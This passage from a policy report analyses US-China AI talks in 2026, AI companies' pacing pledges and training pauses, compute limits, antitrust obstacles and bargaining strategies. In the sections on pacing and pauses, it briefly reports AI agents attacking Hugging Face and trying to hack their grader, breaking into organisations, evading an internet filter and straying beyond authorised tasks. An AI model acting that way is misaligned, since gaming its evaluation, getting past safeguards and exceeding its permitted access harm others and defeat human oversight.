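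After the September summit, each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, where AI is seventh. The table compares the two governments' lists from the September summit and from the November meeting in Shenzhen.

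| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| September: purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| September: next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| September: incidents | A communication channel | A communication channel |
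| November: safety | "Joint guardrails" | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |
| November: human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |
| Compute limits or inspections | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The September accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for any kind of AI, and the White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term. Xinhua calls the technology AI throughout its list.

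Washington and Beijing agreed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents but left its terms vague. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek trade publication InfoCom, notes that the channel had no starting date and that the White House had not said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. A channel like this could still help verify a compute limit one day, because governments would need some way to ask about a suspicious data centre, but on its own it lets each government choose what to report.

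Within a week, Trump seemed to have moved away from cooperation, judging by The Star's 2 October headline, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

In November Trump changed his tone again. After an hour-long meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if regulation would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The next day he announced the "joint guardrails". HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports that he told NBC, in remarks about the China visit, that both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

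Bessent made the most concrete claim in a television interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. If his account is right, either promise would go beyond the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

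No written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contains the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the official Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. His remark is compatible with what Bessent described but much more general. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (28 November 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

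It is also unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the exchange planned for November or officials held a separate session. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

Compute appears in public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting only as a source of friction, though officials may have discussed it privately. The United States had announced its rule on rented chips a few days earlier, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

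### How far does perceived position explain this?

Trump has said that he refuses to slow down because the United States is ahead, but a lead can also be a reason to slow down. By Amodei's rule, a president who believed he was a year or more ahead could pause for months without losing first place. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a large enough advantage takes full precautions. A joint freeze on chips would also have locked in the American advantage. Trump did not ask for a pause, full precautions or a freeze.

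Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team believes in the disaster and wants to avoid it. Someone who considers the danger a hoax, as Trump does, has no reason to slow down, however large his lead. Trump also thinks the winner takes everything, which gives him a reason to keep racing. If he believed in the danger, the lead he claims might have been a reason to slow down instead.

The change between September and November also suggests that a country's position in the race doesn't fully explain its willingness to consider limits. Trump said both times that the United States was leading by a lot, yet he went from wanting to leave AI alone to announcing joint guardrails. In between, the Republicans lost ground in midterm elections in which voters from both parties had opposed the unchecked growth of data centres, and technology outages in the United States led Trump to replace the White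 House's cyber director. He also wanted results from a summit, and a loosely worded promise on AI is easier to agree on than a deal on chips.

Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that the elections had not altered Trump's basic approach to China. So many events happened close together that nobody can say which one changed his language on AI. His policy moved in the opposite direction, as his administration tightened China's access to compute in the same week as the summit. He became more open to promises that would preserve the US lead, but not to any that would reduce it. The US position in the race may therefore explain which limits Trump will consider better than it explains when he is willing to talk about them.

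Industry leaders have pressed for different policies. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported a coordinated slowdown, and Trump ignored them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, dismissed the risks and wanted to sell more chips to China, as did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In September the administration's view of a slowdown was closer to Huang's.

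On chips, though, Huang's side lost in November. He had resigned days earlier in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and Lutnick was under attack for his relationship with Huang. BIS is part of Lutnick's department, but it said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The shift in the balance of power in Washington that month probably explains the timing of the rule better than any measurement of Chinese AI, since the American lead over China had not suddenly changed.

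Financial concerns also affect Washington's willingness to accept limits, independently of the race. Trump's condition that regulation must not destroy trillions of dollars of value would apply even if China complied perfectly with an agreement. A compute ceiling low enough to affect American companies would reduce the value of data centres they have already paid for. Some politicians would accept that cost. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A different Congress or president could therefore choose another policy even if the American lead stayed the same.

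China's behaviour is harder to interpret, because nobody has publicly offered it a limit that would bind both countries. Its objections to export controls are weak evidence of how it would respond to such a limit, since almost any country would object to a restriction that applied only to itself. The proposals for open-source AI and the low H200 orders are consistent with a country that is behind and expects to catch up, but also with a government that distrusts American suppliers and wants an independent chip industry regardless of who is ahead.

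Washington and Beijing clearly distrust each other, but they have not yet begun arguing about inspections the way the United States and the Soviet Union did for years. Their record so far therefore can't show whether they would accept inspections, only that neither has thought it worthwhile to ask for them in public.

Washington and Beijing have started with subjects on which neither has to give up an advantage. A country gives up little by warning a rival about an AI agent that has escaped from its developer, and both countries would suffer if criminals used AI to attack banks or power stations. The military promise may also require little of them, because neither side has described any way to check it. On 30 September, seven weeks before Bessent announced the promise, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of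 AI and drones.

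## When do AI companies accept limits on their own training?

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own training in 2026, although no law required it and neither the US nor the Chinese government had asked them to. The companies chose what to stop and when to start again. No leading developer appears to have asked for a legal ceiling on its own training compute, and the companies' promises usually depend on what their rivals do.

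### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to stop developing and deploying more capable models if the company couldn't put the required protections in place in time (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

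In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry. Instead, it promises to delay in two situations. The table gives the wording in force since July 2026, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and adds a third situation that neither promise covers.

| Situation when "highly capable" models arrive | What Anthropic promises |
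|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

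A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research doubles the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

Anthropic's promise about a lead allows it to use up that lead on safety but never requires it to fall behind. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, without specifying a number of months, and admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The policy promises least in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in most of the race models, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

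OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how much a rival's weak safeguards could weaken OpenAI's, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its decision to adopt some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

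OpenAI's 2018 charter covers the opposite case, in which OpenAI is behind. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close, before OpenAI does, to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and OpenAI would have to accept that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise.

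Among these companies' statements, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) comes closest to proposing a compute limit. OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used to train new models. It gave no date, number or way to check compliance. Many people regarded OpenAI as the leader at the time, and an equal limit on growth would have preserved its lead.

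### Amodei's plan for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI now helps build the next generation of AI, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and tried to hack the program grading the agents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

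He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. With current models, he expects an extra year or two of safety research to reduce the risk greatly.

The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from governments, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in this order.

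The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei models a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself on the SALT missile agreements. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside.

Neither part of the essay lists a ceiling on training compute among its steps or principles. The first part says that pacing doesn't mean halting model training, and concedes that limits on inputs, which would include compute, may be "gameable". Anthropic came closest to supporting a verified halt in an earlier report. Fudan University summarises that report's proposal as a conditional pause in which leading developers in several countries would stop together, with effective verification and with both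 the United States and China taking part.

Amodei's rule that democracies may slow down only by as much as their lead over China also applies to limits on companies' own training. He wants tighter controls on chips and distillation to protect that lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic had already argued for widening the American advantage in compute.

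### A speed limit in days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei turns the plan into principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess risks, let outsiders test their models and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement, and would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

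The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could be used to help develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the period and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, with an exemption for safety work.

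Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every six months, and each one lets it do research twice as fast as the last. With a 14-day wait, it would lose a week's progress every six months, or about 4 percent. It would lose about 16 percent with a 60-day wait and about 25 percent with a 90-day wait, which is two to three months' progress a year. If every American company lost that much and Chinese progress didn't slow at all, a seven-month American lead would last 2.3 to 3.5 years. It would probably last longer, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from.

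In Gan's model, a leader that let only older models help with AI research faced a slightly higher risk of catastrophe than one that raced. This is a reason to doubt that such a rule would help if only one country adopted it. But Amodei's waiting period is temporary, and he combines it with testing and safety thresholds that Gan's version leaves out.

Part 2 rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. That objection applies mainly to a pause by one side. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's answer would matter a great deal for a verified compute limit. He might refuse even then, because Amodei's essay also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

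The essay does support three bills that restrict compute: the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales, and the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. All three target foreign buyers, especially those in China.

### Who agreed to slow down?

Employees asked for pacing before most of their employers did. In late July 2026, workers from every leading American developer published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which eventually had more than 1,300 signatures. It asks the US government to support international work on the technical tools and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which asks governments to create the option of slowing down. That is much easier to support than a slowdown with a set start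 date. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei and several chief scientists among the signatories, and reports the complaint that these people could in theory stop the work themselves.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported Amodei's September essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman promised to let in embedded evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Musk's company had not set out a plan to slow down, according to TVN24's *Bez zmian. Ta trójka miała przekonać Trumpa*.

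Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued instead that each company has "the responsibility and incentive" to set a safe pace for itself, though he was open to outside evaluators, according to a news report excerpted in Celebitchy's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang convinced Trump to block AI regulatory agency*.

| Company | Position in autumn 2026 | Response to pacing | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Near the front with Anthropic | Agreed | Promised embedded evaluators and paused some training |
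| Google DeepMind | Third of the three leading American developers | Agreed | Released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November |
| SpaceXAI | Behind the leading three | Agreed in three words | Announced no plan to slow down |
| Meta | Behind the leading three | Saw no need to coordinate | Accepted the idea of evaluators |
| Nvidia | Sells chips to developers | Denied that safety requires less speed | Opposed a new regulator |
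| Z.ai and Moonshot AI | Months behind, with open-weight models | No public reply found | Continued development |

Hassabis had not agreed to a particular pace, so Google's four releases don't prove that it broke a promise. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes Z.ai and Moonshot as "turning the crank" while Americans debated a slowdown. Global Times attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but that doesn't show what Chinese developers would accept.

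In July, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American brokers. White House officials expected it to test advanced models before wide release. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke to President Trump and stalled the plan. They feared the body would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

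Accounts of Zuckerberg's call with Trump on 17 August differ. A senior official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the plan, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*. Another person said that Zuckerberg only wanted its members to share Trump's approach to AI, and that Trump had called him. According to Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026), Zuckerberg warned that losing "even a month" could risk the American lead over China.

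These positions are only weak evidence that leading in the race makes companies more willing to accept rules. Nvidia profits from chip sales whoever is ahead, and Musk changed his language within weeks without his company gaining or losing much ground. The three endorsements also committed companies to little, because none named a rate of progress that a company could later be shown to have exceeded.

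### What did the companies actually stop?

The pauses of 2026 are better evidence than the endorsements, because they delayed work the companies wanted to do. The table draws on the companies' own posts and on reports by Axios and the Press Trust of India. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model improves by trial and error.

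| Company and month | What it stopped | How long | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests |
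| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards | Incidents in which agents got past restrictions |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, but a wish for better security and alignment |

News reports differ on the reason for OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training evaded an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

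Anthropic's November delay is the only one in the table that did not follow an incident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic still made some progress towards the next model. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

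Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead that size. But only Anthropic stopped, so it lost more ground to OpenAI and Google than the United States lost to China.

His description of the race also suggests that the "significant lead" promise will seldom apply. If rivals are usually a few months behind, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that none of them is about to build a highly capable model. Anthropic delayed pretraining anyway, which went beyond its written commitment. It may have acted out of caution, but it may also have had a commercial motive, because it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market earlier that month and its reputation for caution helps to sell its products. Since Anthropic can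 end the delay when it likes, outsiders can't tell from the delay which motive it had.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers would gain much of the revenue American companies would lose by slowing down. Each further step in capability also needs a multiple of the compute used for the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its compute would fall behind less than the size of the cut suggests.

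### Could outsiders check the pauses?

Outsiders could investigate some of the events behind the pauses. The research organisation METR published an independent report on the Hugging Face attack in August. Checking that a company has stopped training is harder, because outsiders can't easily tell what its chips are computing. In Anthropic's case, inspectors would also have to distinguish pretraining from the smaller research projects that continued.

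Embedded evaluators with access to job schedules and training logs could confirm that a large run had not started, which would be a much better check than a satellite photograph. Anthropic says it has begun working with evaluators, but no evaluator appears to have published a report confirming the November delay.

Evaluators have also had less access than the companies promised. thezvi says OpenAI and Anthropic gave them some access, but less than employees have, because full access would have been expensive and exposed intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control describes the same problem between governments. If companies won't show everything to evaluators they chose themselves, they are unlikely to show more to Chinese inspectors.

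AI evaluators are also less independent than bank supervisors, who work for the government. Companies invite the evaluators and may pay them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. None of this shows that an evaluator has hidden anything, but a rival government would have little reason to rely on what evaluators say.

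### The accord and the laws

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Musk's AI business, also called SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use outside auditors and give a board committee responsibility for safety, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Press accounts of its terms mention no limit on compute or the pace of training. Companies that had called for a slowdown and companies that had opposed one both signed, which suggests that the accord required little change from any of them.

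Laws have divided the companies more. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 1e26 FLOP and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that a rule based on size could miss dangerous smaller models.

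SB 53, the California transparency law that replaced it in 2025, has the same compute threshold but lighter duties. The heaviest of these duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the law and, according to Amodei, proposed an early version of this exemption for smaller companies. New York's RAISE Act also began with a threshold of 1e26 FLOP. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped to fund, announced a campaign against the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

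A year later Brockman and Altman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. A limit on capability would be harder to check before training than a limit on compute. Brockman's two positions may be consistent, since a person can oppose state laws and still want a national or global law. But companies' preference for which government regulates them can greatly affect whether they are regulated at all.

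In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called this "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*, and the Senate removed the ban. In his November 2026 essay, he proposed letting states go further than a federal law in most areas and leaving AI companies liable for harm even if they had followed every rule.

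### Do the leaders want rules that hurt their rivals?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and design it for their own benefit. This is known as regulatory capture, and critics accuse Anthropic of attempting it. The American Conservative argues that the rules proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would create a cartel of established companies because start-ups couldn't afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes a similar complaint and adds that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would hold the off switch.

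The exemption in SB 53 partly answers this charge. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue avoids the most expensive duties, and compute thresholds usually exempt companies that train only small models. But a fixed cost is still a larger burden for a medium-sized company than for a very large one. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 2 percent of its revenue, while one with $50 billion would pay 0.02 percent. Compliance costs are a poor explanation for why Meta or SpaceXAI would oppose a regulator, since neither is short of money. They had more reason to fear delay, or an agency in which the three leading companies had the most influence.

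Who gains from a rule depends on its design. Requiring a certificate for every model that reaches a certain level of capability could protect the leader. The leader may already have its certificate, or may have reached that level before the rule began, while each follower must stop and wait when it gets there. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does, would delay the leader but not a follower training a slightly weaker model. A fixed ceiling on training runs would be even worse for the leader.

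By that standard, Amodei's speed limit doesn't look like a simple attempt to hold back competitors, but certification and expensive audits could still favour the companies that helped write the rules. His opposition to legal immunity is also evidence against that motive, since a company seeking protection would normally want immunity. So is the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic in March 2026, which suggests the company had little control over the government at the time. Anthropic would pass a stronger test if it supported a fixed compute ceiling while it was ahead, but it hasn't done so.

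Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The ban would stop both leading and trailing companies from building it, so it is less open to the charge of regulatory capture, but Amodei opposes it.

### Why can't the companies simply agree?

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to limit training. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement to restrict output as one of the clearest violations. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to train smaller models or release them less often, a customer could sue, claiming that they had conspired to offer less, and could collect three times its losses if it won.

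Good intentions may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for public safety. An AI company might persuade a court that a narrow safety standard helps customers, but it would have a harder time defending an agreement whose stated purpose was to slow everyone down.

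Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let rival companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Without a waiver, the companies can still pause separately, publish their safety methods and lobby together for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, though a favourable answer doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

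The structure of an agreement affects its legal risk. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause related work when any of them finds one. Such a pause responds to a specific danger and ends once developers have dealt with it. A general ceiling on compute would restrict every large developer whether or not its model was dangerous, so companies would find it harder to defend as a private agreement. Congress could impose the same ceiling by law, which would bind companies without any agreement among them.

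## What terms could both a leader and a follower accept?

Since neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other a limit on training compute, the most detailed proposed terms come from researchers, think tanks and Anthropic. Any terms have to satisfy both a leader that wants to keep its advantage and a follower that wants to keep its chance of catching up, because either can refuse if it expects to do better without a deal. The table compares five approaches.

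| Approach | Fear it mainly answers | What someone must verify | Why China might agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the American lead, then negotiate | China overtaking during a slowdown | Nothing in China at first, then whatever the later agreement limits | To restrain American AI that it can't match |
| Threaten to slow China's AI unless both countries pace | China racing on while American companies slow down | The pace of development in both countries | To escape the threat and slow its rival |
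| Share technology in return for restraint | China missing the benefits of AI | That China avoids the forbidden work and the United States shares what it promised | To get tested technology cheaply |
| Slow down together and publish AI research (Plan A) | Losing control of AI, or a rival controlling it | Chips, what they compute, and research | To reach the frontier |
| Declare large training runs in advance | A sudden advance by the rival | Chips and large training runs | To get warning without giving up its own training |

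### Widening the lead first

Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, that the United States should get much further ahead before it expects a serious agreement. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. He put China eight months behind, and he thinks a country that believes it can close a gap of that size will not agree to give up the chance.

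He bases this partly on the two governments' 2024 dialogue on AI safety. The United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

McGuire considers three ways to change China's position. The United States could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its promises. It could wait for an AI crisis frightening enough to change minds, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did nine months before the test ban of 1963. Or it could tighten the controls and extend its lead to 18 or 24 months. He prefers the third option because the other two gamble on Chinese goodwill or on a catastrophe. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a wide and growing gap would see American AI as a danger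 to their own security and welcome even modest limits on it. They would also be more likely to comply, because they would expect superior American models to help detect and punish cheating.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends a lead of 12 to 24 months, which the company thinks the United States could secure through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Anthropic worries that in a close race companies would rush out new models and governments would be afraid to regulate them, much as the race models predict. It also doubts that Chinese developers are careful enough. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes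 with these developers, so it would also benefit commercially from holding them back.

The first stage of this strategy is easy to start because it needs no Chinese inspectors or signatures, but it leaves verification for later. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead for similar reasons, to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in talks. They would also fund the technology that rivals would need to check an agreement now. This seems sensible, because a large lead would be of little use in negotiations if nobody had built the equipment.

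Widening a lead takes time. If China advances at a fraction r of the American pace, the raw lead grows by 1 − r months every month, so going from 8 to 18 months takes:

10 / (1 − r) months

If China advances at half the American pace, the American lead would take 20 months to grow from 8 to 18 months. At 80 percent of the American pace, it would take more than four years. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. For the lead to grow from 8 months in May 2026 to 18 months by the end of 2028, China would have to advance at no more than about two-thirds of the American pace. For it to reach 24 months by then, China's pace could be no more than about half.

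Despite export controls, the American lead averaged only seven months from 2023 to 2025. McGuire blames loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips, or make their own with American equipment. The November 2026 rule narrowed one of these loopholes. But GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes even that rule as the administration's compromise between tightening controls and not antagonising China too much just before a summit. A president who wants warm relations with Xi will find it hard to keep up maximum pressure.

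Even if the strategy worked and put the United States two years ahead, the United States would need an agreement less than it does now. McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage at that point, but he doesn't explain why Washington would accept limits on itself. Trump already treats the American lead as a reason not to open up. In Gan's model, a longer catch-up time allows a longer pause, but a follower that expects a smaller share of the benefits agrees to a shorter one.

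ChinaTalk questions whether the United States needs a wider lead to slow down. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another, sheltered from the wind. If American companies accepted limits on compute or automated research, they would lose some of their lead but probably not all of it, because slower American progress would also give Chinese developers less help. If that is right, Washington could accept some restraint now, without a deal. It could also offer more in negotiations, since it would be giving up less than it thought.

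Some supporters of American leadership reject binding limits no matter how large the lead is. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that authoritarian governments would cheat when their security was at stake, while rivals used the limits on American companies to catch up. They also think monitoring would require access to models, data and code that no company would grant. The monitoring objection is weaker against a compute limit, because counting chips doesn't require such access. The cheating objection assumes that the United States would stay bound while others cheated, but Gan's pause ends as soon as inspectors discover a breakout.

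### Trading pressure for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China, then offer to drop the threat in exchange for an agreement in which both countries slow down.

The threat would use much the same tools as McGuire's strategy, since Washington's strongest leverage over Chinese AI is its control of chips and chipmaking equipment. But McGuire would apply the pressure first and negotiate once the lead had grown, while Goldstein and Salib would use it to bargain. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) called international collaboration the rational American response after DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1. By October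 2026, Goldstein and Salib thought a threat would be needed to secure cooperation.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that Chinese leaders value an open race at 5 points, a deal that leaves them second at 4, and a race under heavy throttling at 3. Without a threat of throttling, they refuse the deal. If they believe the threat, they sign, because the deal is worth more than a throttled race. However, they must also believe that the throttling will stop once they sign. If they expect it to continue, the deal may be worth only 2 points, and they refuse again.

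Chinese leaders could be harder to convince that Washington would stop restricting chips for long than that it can restrict them, because it has repeatedly reversed its policy on chip sales. Congress might also block any relaxation. One partial solution would be to release chips or equipment in stages, as inspectors confirmed that each side was complying.

China can also make threats. According to GZERO Media, China retaliated so effectively in the 2025 trade war that Trump backed down. If China responded to throttling by restricting goods that American industry depends on, both countries could be worse off and no closer to a deal. Throttling could also become less effective over time by strengthening Huawei.

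Even without the threat, the claim that China would not accept permanent second place rules out a permanent freeze on chips or a fixed ratio, since either would lock in China's position. A fixed ceiling on training runs would not lock it in, and might be worth 6 points to China in the scoring above, more than an open race. A temporary pause might also be acceptable. History only partly supports the claim, since Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922.

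### Technology in return for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader in AI could make a similar bargain, sharing some discoveries with a follower that stays out of the most dangerous work.

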